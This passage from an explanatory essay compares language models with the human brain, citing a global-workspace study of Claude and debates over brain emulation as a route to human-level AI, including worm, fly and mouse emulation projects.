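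### A shared workspace inside Claude

The most detailed evidence that models resemble the human brain concerns how information moves within them. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. People can report something or reason about it deliberately only when it enters a shared workspace that many processors can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so most of the brain's activity never enters it.

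Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each layer of a model reads and updates a long list of numbers, h, for every word in the text. The researchers measured how a small change to h in a middle layer affects the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

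J_ℓ = E[∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}]

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the word, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E is the average. Multiplying a layer's activity by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that turns the model's final layer into words, gives a score for each word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activity makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

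For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time on 50 questions that needed a similar unstated intermediate step.

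The word-linked activity accounts for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in a typical concept's representation, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the word-linked part of the representation with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they replaced the rest of the representation.

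Other abilities don't depend on this word-linked activity. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activity. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the difference between deliberate and automatic processing in people.

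They also report three structural signatures of a workspace:

| Signature | What they found |
|---|---|
| A separate stage | The activity behaves like a workspace only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers |
| Limited capacity | About 25 word-linked patterns are active at once; in a list of unrelated words, only about six of those already read remain |
| Broadcasting | Later layers amplify these patterns up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and certain attention heads pass them between words |

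To test the broadcasting, they switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads that were best at relaying the patterns. The model then reported an artificially inserted concept 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Switching off the same number of other heads caused no such fall.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the brain's full architecture in the model. The model has no obviously separate processors for different kinds of input, and it broadcasts information in one pass through its layers, whereas loops between brain regions are important in the theory. According to the theory, information also enters the brain's workspace by "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing jump in activity. When the researchers blended the names of two countries in a sentence, the model's early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but the later ones settled sharply on one country.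 The researchers consider it unclear whether this is the same process as ignition.

One of the matching properties was also built into the search. The researchers looked for activity linked to words that the model might produce, so it isn't surprising that the model can report what they found. The finding that the same activity carries intermediate steps in reasoning is more significant. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) provides some outside scrutiny. The two neuroscientists helped develop the neuronal version of the theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers before publication, and some of the later experiments were partly a response to this exchange.

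Even if the comparison holds, a shared workspace is a rough similarity. Software engineers can give many programs access to a common store of data without copying the brain, and two systems with such a store could still reason through quite different steps.

### Likeness that comes from human text

Much of the likeness in these studies has a simpler explanation. Companies train language models to predict text that people wrote, so a model can pick up human habits and mistakes from the text, whether or not the task requires them. The argument that hard tasks narrow the range of solutions depends on the likeness coming from the task instead.

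The addition study shows that a model's explanation of its own method can be misleading. Claude's explanation matches the many descriptions of carrying a 1 in its training text. But that text didn't describe how the network should arrange its own features for adding, and the network learned a different method. Anyone who judged by the explanation alone would have wrongly concluded that Claude adds the way schools teach.

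Studdiford and Lupyan checked one version of this explanation. They measured how common the word sequences in each question were, and how improbable the wording was according to GPT-2, a much older model. The newer models still helped predict human accuracy after they controlled for both measures. This makes simple word statistics an unlikely explanation, but a large model can learn much subtler patterns from human writing. They also found that the models with the highest scores resembled people less, which counts against the idea that doing the task well requires human-like processing.

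A better test would be to train the same kind of network twice on the same task, once on material from people and once on material without human influence, then compare both versions with people. If both resembled people equally, the task would be a more likely cause of the resemblance than the human material. None of these studies did this, but Mondorf and colleagues came closest. Besides testing language models, they trained two networks, VARC and TRM, from scratch on computer-generated puzzles, with no human text.

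Their accuracy figures allow a rough comparison of which concepts are hard for each system. The rankings of the 16 concepts are almost the same for two of the language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B (correlation 0.93), but the correlation between Qwen3.5-27B and VARC is only 0.43. Inside-and-outside puzzles were VARC's best category but ranked thirteenth for Qwen3.5-27B. All three systems did badly at counting and ordering, which suggests that something about those tasks is hard even for systems that differ considerably. VARC also has a different design and a much lower overall score, so the missing text may not explain why it differs from the others. The comparison can't show which system is most like people, because no human scores exist for the new puzzles.

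Cao and Yamins discuss vision networks that predicted activity in the visual cortex. These are better evidence that learning a task can make a network resemble the brain, although some human influence remains because people took and labelled the photographs the networks learned from. Researchers usually predict the neurons' activity by fitting a linear formula to the network's activity. A good fit shows that the network contains information related to the neurons' activity, but not that it processes that information in the same steps as the brain.

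### The findings at each level

| Level | What the findings support |
|---|---|
| Output | Models match or beat people on several text-based tests, but the 2025 models did far worse than people on puzzles shown as pictures |
| Errors | Models often make the same kinds of mistakes as people, but on the ARC puzzles they make them on different items |
| Representations | Activity inside a model can help to predict human accuracy, and models don't group puzzles by the designers' concepts |
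| Algorithm | One model adds by a different method from the one it describes; Claude shares information in a way that partly resembles a theory of the brain |
| Physical organisation | No close match, and none of these studies set out to find one |

Language models and brains differ in physical organisation, which is clear without an experiment. A language model is a large set of numbers that ordinary computer chips multiply and add, and the same model can run on different chips. A brain is a living network of cells whose regions send signals back and forth. The design also differs, since the workspace that Gurnee and colleagues describe lacks the loops that the theory attributes to the brain. A detailed comparison would also need a map of the brain's connections, which researchers can't infer from a model's performance.

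## Checking whether the definition makes brain emulation the main route

An ability-based definition doesn't require copying a brain. But brains are the only things known to have the full range of human abilities, so copying one can look like the obvious way to build a machine with the same abilities. An argument from Chalmers supports part of this idea.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers sets out the argument in three premises and a conclusion:

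1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something stops people from using that capacity, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Things that might stop people from building AI include a nuclear war and a decision not to go ahead.

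Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense. Anyone who rejects premise 1 would have to claim that non-mechanical processes help determine what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way that no emulation could reproduce.

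Chalmers gives two reasons for premise 2. The first is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. The second, from physics, is that if a computer can simulate microscopic processes as closely as anyone likes, it can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. In his reply to critics, he offered a rough timetable. He thought researchers would probably be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and one more for the body and its surroundings. Slow progress in emulation research over the next few decades would therefore not refute him.

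Premise 3 is nearly true by definition. An emulation reproduces the brain's approximate behaviour, which is all that Chalmers's behavioural measure of intelligence requires. But the premise also depends on which humans set the standard. A perfect emulation of an average adult would be only as capable as that adult, so it would miss the Competent level proposed by Morris and colleagues, which uses skilled adults as its standard. It would also fail the definition that AI Impacts quoted from two expert surveys, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A working emulation is therefore sufficient for human-level AI only if one person could meet the definition and the definition ignores cost.

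### Whether anyone could copy a brain from physics alone

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the argument from physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, discuss a version based on a principle from the physicist David Deutsch, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over time according to

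U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here H describes the energy of the system, t is time, ħ is a constant of nature, and U(t) is the operation that turns the system's starting state into its state at time t. If the brain is such a system, a quantum computer could in principle compute what the brain will do.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that the formula is useless without H and the starting state. For a brain, that means describing about 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. They claim that nobody can obtain such a description, not that nobody could compute the result from it.

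This is a serious objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one to emulation as Chalmers defines it, which only has to reproduce behaviour approximately. An emulation of a pocket calculator can ignore the positions of its atoms, because the calculator's answers depend only on how its circuits switch. Nobody knows whether the brain also has a level below which the details have little effect on behaviour, and experiments would have to settle that.

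Landgrebe and Smith also object that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not forecast an open environment. But a person can't forecast one either. By their own account, the brain can respond adequately to such an environment without preparation. An exact copy would presumably do the same, and a definition of human-level AI doesn't require more than that.

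### Why sufficient doesn't mean necessary

Suppose that all three of Chalmers's premises are true. Let E stand for "someone emulates a human brain" and A for "human-level AI exists". The argument then supports

E → A

The claim that emulation is necessary (A → E) doesn't follow from the claim that it is sufficient (E → A). Taking the train is sufficient for getting from London to Edinburgh, but it isn't necessary, because people can also fly.

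A more cautious claim is that emulation is the most likely route. This doesn't follow either, because it depends on how quickly the alternatives succeed. Human-level AI arrives when the fastest method works:

T_A = min(T_emulation, T_learning, T_evolution, T_programming, …)

Each T is the date on which a method succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emulation is certain to succeed in 2090 and that machine learning has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding before then. Emulation then has at most a 30 per cent chance of coming first. Chalmers doesn't make the mistake of inferring that emulation will come first because it will work. He writes that his arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained".

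The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave emulation a much larger role. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would exist by 2030, and his dates depend on estimates of when people will be able to emulate an entire human brain. One advantage of this approach is that the brain is a known target, so a forecaster can ask how finely a scanner must record it and how much computing the copy will need, whereas nobody can measure how close researchers are to discovering an unknown algorithm. Brute-force emulation would also avoid the need to find the right algorithms, which Chalmers considered the biggest obstacle to AI. In his reply, Chalmers agrees that physical emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding, which researchers could then gain by experimenting on the copy.

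Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found Kurzweil's estimates for brain emulation too optimistic. Even if they were right, Kurzweil could still be right about when human-level AI will arrive, because the formula for T_A makes the date of emulation only an upper limit on that date. If emulation takes until 2100, another method may still produce human-level AI by 2030.

### The evolutionary argument and other methods

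Chalmers's other argument is that people can produce human-level intelligence because evolution did. This argument doesn't involve copying a brain. Chalmers suggests adding that evolution produced this intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", to make clear what an opponent would have to deny.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised a subtler objection, which Chalmers discusses in his reply. Even if intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how hard it is will live on one of those planets. Evolution's success here is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, and people who tried to repeat the process might fail.

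One answer is that some intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, which this kind of selection doesn't explain. Another is the self-indication assumption, a principle of favouring hypotheses on which more observers exist. It favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because the universe would then contain more intelligent beings. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this principle, but he still thinks the doubts are serious enough to rely mainly on the emulation argument rather than the evolutionary one. This judgement is about which argument better shows that AI is possible, not whether engineers will succeed with emulation first.

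He lists two further methods, direct programming and machine learning. All four would satisfy an ability-based definition if they worked, though they require very different things:

| Method | What its builders need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | A detailed recording of a brain, and a computer able to run it | A theory of how the brain produces intelligence |
| Artificial evolution | A varied population of systems, and a way to select the better ones | A map of the brain |
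| Machine learning | A starting system, a learning algorithm and a suitable environment | A map of the brain, and most of the finished program |
| Direct programming | The finished program, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world | A map of the brain, and a period of training |

In 2010 Chalmers doubted that direct programming would succeed but didn't rule out any of the other methods. He also warned that every method had proved surprisingly difficult. The pioneers of each had typically made optimistic predictions, many of them reasonable at the time, and then been disappointed.

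Some of Chalmers's opponents think the brain does something no ordinary computer program can do. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, believes it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require AI to be a computer program. If the brain relies on unusual physical processes, engineers might build a device that uses them too.

### The claim that emulation is the only way

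Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, make emulation even more important than Kurzweil does, and then argue that it can't be done. They define AGI as AI whose intelligence equals or exceeds that of human beings, or which can cope with the problems in people's surroundings at least about as well as people can. Their argument, slightly shortened, is:

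| Step | Claim |
|---|---|
| A1 | Building an AGI requires technology with intelligence at least comparable to that of humans |
| A2 | The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software |
| B1 | Emulating a system's behaviour in software requires a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour |
| B2 | Nobody can build such a model of a complex system |
| B3 | The human neurocognitive system is a complex system |
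| B4 | So nobody can emulate it in software |
| C | So AGI is impossible |

The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. The conclusion follows from the premises, but A2 is essential because without it, B4 would rule out only one way of building an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore depends on emulation being necessary for AGI, unlike Chalmers's, which depends on it being sufficient.

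They use "complex" in a technical sense. In a complex system, parts come and go and change their functions, energy from outside keeps the system from settling down, the boundary with the surroundings keeps shifting, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones. A car engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, and engineers can predict its behaviour from equations. The weather has the features of a complex system, and they argue that the brain of a foraging parrot does too. They say that modelling complex systems would take discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they compare the impossibility of AGI to that of a perpetual motion machine.

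A2 is a claim about every possible method, so they also have to address the alternatives. Their main argument against all of them is that a computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. If nobody can model a complex system well enough, it makes no difference whether programmers write the model by hand or a machine learns it. They are confident that this will also apply to types of model nobody has invented yet.

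They also argue, more specifically, that success at Go doesn't carry over to the rest of life, because games have fixed rules and a limited set of possible positions. They deny that anyone could obtain a new, non-human kind of intelligence by engineering a complex system that isn't a machine. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) had already argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that any AGI must be able to reproduce human behaviour in conversation, and that no mathematical model of that behaviour is possible.

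None of this shows that an AGI would have to copy a brain. The general reason applies to everything a computer can run, including programs that don't resemble a nervous system. Their strongest argument is that any AGI would need a good model of some complex system, whether a brain, a conversation or the outside world. That is a claim about the limits of mathematics. Anyone who accepts it doesn't need A2, while those who reject it still need another reason to believe that only emulation could work.

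### How close a copy has to be

The word "emulation" also causes confusion. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, describes a spectrum of likeness between two systems. At one end, which he calls simulation, a system only has to give the same output as the other for each input. At the other end, which he calls emulation, it also has to use the same algorithm, perhaps with the same arrangement of data. In his terms, merge sort simulates insertion sort but doesn't emulate it.

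Landgrebe and Smith define an emulation as one thing's imitation of another's behaviour. Rapaport reads this as close to the strict end of his spectrum, but the words would also fit the loose end. If imitating results is enough, A2 nearly repeats the definition of AGI and gives engineers no guidance on copying a brain. If the machine has to reproduce the brain's internal processes, A2 does make brain emulation the only route, but then it needs an argument that no other process could achieve the same results.

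Rapaport thinks most AI researchers need only simulation. He points out that no generic human brain exists, so an emulation would have to copy a particular person's. He credits his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro with observing that human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall within it. People don't drive perfectly, for example, so he doubts that a self-driving car needs a mathematical proof of its safety. It could have some kinds of accidents that people never have and still have fewer serious accidents overall.

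Rapaport also distinguishes between what nobody can do now and what nobody could ever do. Landgrebe and Smith may have shown that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully. To show that nobody ever could, they would need something like the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They cite that proof as an example of mathematical impossibility, but Rapaport objects that they offer no such proof for complex systems. They appeal partly to physicists such as Richard Feynman, who in their account concluded that the necessary advance would never come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

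In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan Simon (2024) grants for the sake of argument that nobody can reliably model some complex systems. He then distinguishes emulating a particular brain, accurately enough to predict what that person will do, from emulating a type of system, which would produce another thinker of the same general kind. A forecaster who can't tell where a particular hurricane will come ashore may still have a good model of how hurricanes behave. An ability-based definition requires at most the second kind of emulation, although someone who hopes to survive death as a computer program may need the first.

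Simon also questions what it means to "cope" with a complex world. People don't cope if coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather and the stock market. If it means getting by as people do, rough and often mistaken models may be enough, and computers can have those.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematicians can't adequately model any complex system, even a parrot. They deny that this argument requires perfection, and they accept that partial success is possible. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, and in 2026 they describe large language models as workable partial models that produce mostly correct syntax. They add that producing output that resembles a person's does not make a program a complex system.

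A partial model of the brain meets an ability-based definition if it does as well as the chosen people on the chosen tasks, so the definition doesn't require a complete emulation. A weather forecast is also a partial emulation, and it can be good enough for planning a picnic tomorrow but useless for planning one next month. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every partial model falls below the pass mark. Their general claim about complex systems can't establish this, because it doesn't depend on where anyone sets the pass mark.

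### Whether machines can learn human abilities

If learning could never produce human-level AI, there would be one fewer alternative to brain emulation. Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a network with a single layer between its inputs and outputs can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that this shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it, and that it assumes there is a fixed function to find.

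Their own argument against learning starts from how training works. A learning system adjusts itself to reduce its average error on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here f is the system, x_i is an input, y_i is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for getting it wrong. Users care about something else, the expected penalty on inputs that the system will meet later:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

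A low R̂ is good evidence of a low R if the later inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human life, because people and their surroundings are "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over many possible histories. They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability.

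| Average | Calculation | Result per round |
|---|---|---|
| Across many players | (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05 | 5 per cent gain |
| For one player over a long time | √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 | About 5 per cent loss |

The average across all players is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to almost any one player. But anyone with a little programming experience can simulate the gamble and calculate both averages, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, so their argument has to depend on the other features of those systems.

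When later inputs differ from the examples, there is no longer a statistical guarantee of low error. That doesn't mean the error will be high, since the system may have learned something that still applies. People are in a similar position when they rely on past experience in a new job or a foreign country.

Landgrebe and Smith do make a testable prediction. They expect that constantly renewed tests, built from material outside the training data, will show that machines can't cope with novelty. They find support in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it audited, all of which a strong model had often failed. Some companies' models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory. Leaked answers raise scores, while tests that reject correct solutions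 lower them.

Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set designed to limit leaks, when it appeared in 2025. Similar models scored over 70 per cent on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of that gap reflects the harder problems. They also concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, and that models still have some success on tests that resist leaks. That success counts against the claim that machines can only repeat what they have seen.

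Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to learning in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, arguing that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable. This means that no method can do it in a reasonable time once the problem is large. In their formal version of the task, an engineer can sample situations paired with things people might do in them. The engineer must then find a program, no longer than a set length, that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance.

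They prove that no efficient method can solve every version of this task, assuming a conjecture about a large class of hard problems that most computer scientists accept. Efficiency matters because if a method's running time doubled with each extra piece of information in the description of a situation, 300 pieces would take about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The result is more striking because the pass mark is so low that a program could beat chance and still be far from human-level.

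But the result depends on the words "every version". The definition of the task allows almost any pattern of situations and behaviour, including ones that nobody would produce and that might have been scrambled to defeat a learner. Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about this pattern. To repair it, he says, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and take account of the biases that make a particular learning system better at finding some patterns than others. A network that easily learns ordinary human speech might fail to learn a scrambled code, and the proof doesn't show whether human behaviour is more like the speech or the code.

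Rapaport makes a related point about Landgrebe and Smith. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is hard in general, but people still solve many versions of it. A proof about the hardest cases shows that no method will always work, but a method may still work on the cases that matter to an engineer.

The task van Rooij and colleagues define also concerns learning from human behaviour, which is narrower than gaining human abilities. Landgrebe and Smith describe how AlphaGo's developers had two algorithms play each other, which produced strategies not found in the examples they had supplied. A system that improves in this way can surpass people without learning to act like them. So even a complete proof that machines can't learn to imitate people would not rule out machine learning as a route to human-level AI, and it would not show whether anyone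 can copy a brain.

### Why better copies don't become superhuman

Emulation is a less natural route to a system that has to outperform everyone. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that if the first human-level AI comes from an extendible method, its makers can improve the method and soon get AI+, his name for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

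Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since parents can't have cleverer children just by getting better at reproducing. Emulation has the same problem. Improving a poor copy of a brain brings it closer to the original, but once the copy behaves exactly like the original, better copying can't improve it further. A perfect emulation of the world's best mathematician would be no better than the mathematician at mathematics or anything else. It wouldn't qualify as AI+, and it would fall even further short of Bostrom's superintelligence, which has to outdo the best human brains in practically every field.

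Chalmers expects the other methods to be extendible. Programmers can usually improve a program. If a learning algorithm or artificial evolution produces human-level AI, its makers will probably be able to improve the process or run it for longer. Chalmers doesn't find it very plausible that humans happen to be at or near the limit of possible intelligence, or that people can't create anything cleverer than themselves, either of which would be a reason to doubt this. People have already built chess programs that far surpass them at one demanding task, though this doesn't establish that they can do the same for general intelligence.

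Emulation could still speed up progress towards superhuman AI. Chalmers suggests several ways:

- Engineers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, so that they got through more research in the same time. At a thousand times normal speed, a copied scientist would do a year's work in less than nine hours.
- They could run many copies together.
- They could modify the copies to make them more intelligent.
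- They could study the copies to learn how the brain produces intelligence, then use that knowledge to build something better.

Whether the fast copy is superhuman depends on the definition. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so for him the copy is no more intelligent than the original. But under a definition that sets a time limit, the copy would beat the scientist on any job too long for a person to finish within the limit. A thousand copies of the best people in different fields might together outperform any individual at almost everything, but someone who follows Bostrom in excluding companies would have to decide whether the group counts as one intellect before calling it superhuman.

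Modifying the copies is the most direct way to exceed human intelligence, but it requires engineers to find out which changes would make a brain more intelligent, which brute-force emulation was supposed to avoid. They could look for a theory, or try random changes on many copies and keep the ones that performed best, which is a form of artificial evolution. Chalmers accepts that reaching AI+ will require another method in addition to emulation, but he thinks copied brains would probably help people find it soon.

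## Comparing progress in brain emulation with progress in trained systems

Chalmers's argument leaves open which method will reach human-level AI first. The claim that brain emulation is the main route is therefore a prediction about how the technology will develop, and progress so far can be evidence for or against it. If the prediction is right, emulations should already reproduce some human abilities, or at least be closer to doing so than systems made in other ways.

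### What an emulation requires

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap after a workshop in Oxford. It divides the work into three steps:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to show the connections between neurons, called synapses. Most people at the workshop thought this would require a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
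2. **Turning the scan into a model.** Software traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses, identifies the types of cell and estimates how they behave.
3. **Simulation.** A computer applies rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, and connects the model to a simulated body and possibly a simulated environment.

They also define emulation more strictly than Chalmers, who asks only for approximate behaviour. Suppose a system's internal state x changes over time, and its outputs O depend on that state:

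x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

Here, I is the input and f is the rule that turns one state into the next. A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F also matches f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulated brain behave within the range they would expect from the original.

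They hypothesise that engineers can do all this with a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how those parts interact, without knowing why any region is organised as it is. This is the idea behind brute-force emulation, though they add that researchers would need some understanding of the brain to know which data to collect and how to test the result. The hypothesis also assumes that details below a certain scale don't matter much to what happens above it. If no such scale exists, they say, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

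Nobody knows where that scale would be, so the roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. The table shows six of them, with the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at each level.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s | Earliest year for a $1 million supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 10^18 | 2019 |
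| 5 | Voltages and currents in separate compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules as well | 10^25 | 2044 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 | 2048 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

For level 6, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* assumes 10^16 compartments with 100 substances in each, or 10^18 quantities. Updating each quantity takes about 1,000 operations and happens 10,000 times a second, so the computer must perform 10^25 operations per second. The workshop's consensus was that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, which leaves the estimate of the required computing power uncertain by a factor of ten million. The years are forecasts of when the hardware would be affordable, regardless of whether anyone would have a brain model to run on it.

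Sandberg and Bostrom require an emulation to be a model that at least produces brain-like activity, such as a sleeping or waking state. They don't count a complete scan, a list of parts or a database. Human-level AI would require much more than brain-like activity, for instance the full range of human behaviour and learning, or the ability to do all the tasks in a human job.

### Worms and flies

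The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections, called a connectome, in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011 and can make a simulated worm crawl. The project's developers compare the movement with tracking data from real worms. But signals go only from the model's neurons to its body, so the simulated worm can't respond to what it touches or smells. OpenWorm hasn't reproduced real worms' ability to learn or to find their way by smell and temperature.

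BAAIWorm (2024) includes feedback from the environment. Its 136 model neurons steer a simulated worm in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical. The developers checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, and compared activity across the network with activity imaged in live worms. The second check is a limited test of the model because they had adjusted its synapses to reproduce the recorded activity.

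The worm's complete wiring diagram has existed for forty years, but no one has yet produced a complete emulation of the worm. One reason is that the worm's neurons also send signals outside their synapses. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on other neurons, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often traveled differently from predictions based on the diagram.

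A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of a whole adult brain, with more than 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of checking by hand. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation the same year. They gave every neuron the same simple properties, set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, and scaled all the connections by a single number that they found by trial and error. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists information missing from the connectome, including the true strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

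The model worked surprisingly well given how much it left out. When Shiu's team activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They tested 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, partly by switching neurons on or off in living flies, and 91 per cent were correct. This is probably the best evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour. The feeding circuit was also the one they had used to set the scaling number, and the model had no body. (Shiu is one of the writers of the 2025 report, which is the source for these figures.)

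In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had given the simulated brain a virtual body. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, a co-founder called this the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce multiple behaviours. The company's video shows a fly that walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl.

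Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains how the parts work together. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world become currents in the model's sensory neurons, and a few of its output neurons then control the body. Two types of output neuron steer, another sets the forward speed, and another extends the mouthparts. A separate model of the fly's visual system supplies what the fly sees. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the makers of that visual model set its connections partly from a connectome and then trained it to detect movement in film clips, so even this demonstration relies on some machine learning.

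The system also had to turn the steering signals into coordinated leg movements. In a real fly, this involves the nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, but FlyWire's map covers only the brain. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released code for the brain model, most of which was already public, but not for the new link to the body. A video shows that the system can produce these movements. Establishing that the copied wiring produces them as it does in a fly would require comparing them with a real fly's movements and testing whether scrambling the wiring disrupts them.

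A newer connectome of a male fly includes the nerve cord and has about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). Within weeks of its release, people posted videos of it apparently playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault, who looked for the source code behind these videos, writes that "we have not uploaded flies" and found that most of the demonstrations did not connect sensation to movement through the brain model. The *Beat Saber* player's creator had trained it heavily on one song, and it couldn't play others. Some projects had added a flexible trained controller that could have learned the game without the brain model.

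The fly also allows a direct comparison of copying and training. Zanichelli and colleagues describe another virtual fly, controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network. Its makers trained the network with rewards and recordings of real flies, and the virtual fly learned to walk, fly and make rapid turns that matched real trajectories. It can do more than Eon's fly has been shown to do, but it is much less useful for understanding how a fly's brain works.

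### Mouse cortex and simulations as large as a human brain

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, and software has identified 523 million synapses between them. People have fully checked only about 2 per cent of the neurons. The map is very useful to neuroscientists because it comes with recordings of the same neurons' activity, but it doesn't produce any behaviour.

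A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. Based on the 2025 report's figures, imaging one in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes, and correcting the result could cost more than a billion dollars at current prices. Eon told reporters in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. To do that, Eon would need either dramatically better mapping or a way to guess most of the wiring.

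Several teams have built much larger simulations by guessing:

| Simulation | Neurons | Source of the wiring | What it reproduced | How its makers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain Project, part of a rat's cortex | 4.2 million | Rules based mainly on which cells lie close together | Patterns of activity, but no behaviour by an animal | Recordings from animals, including responses to whisker movements |
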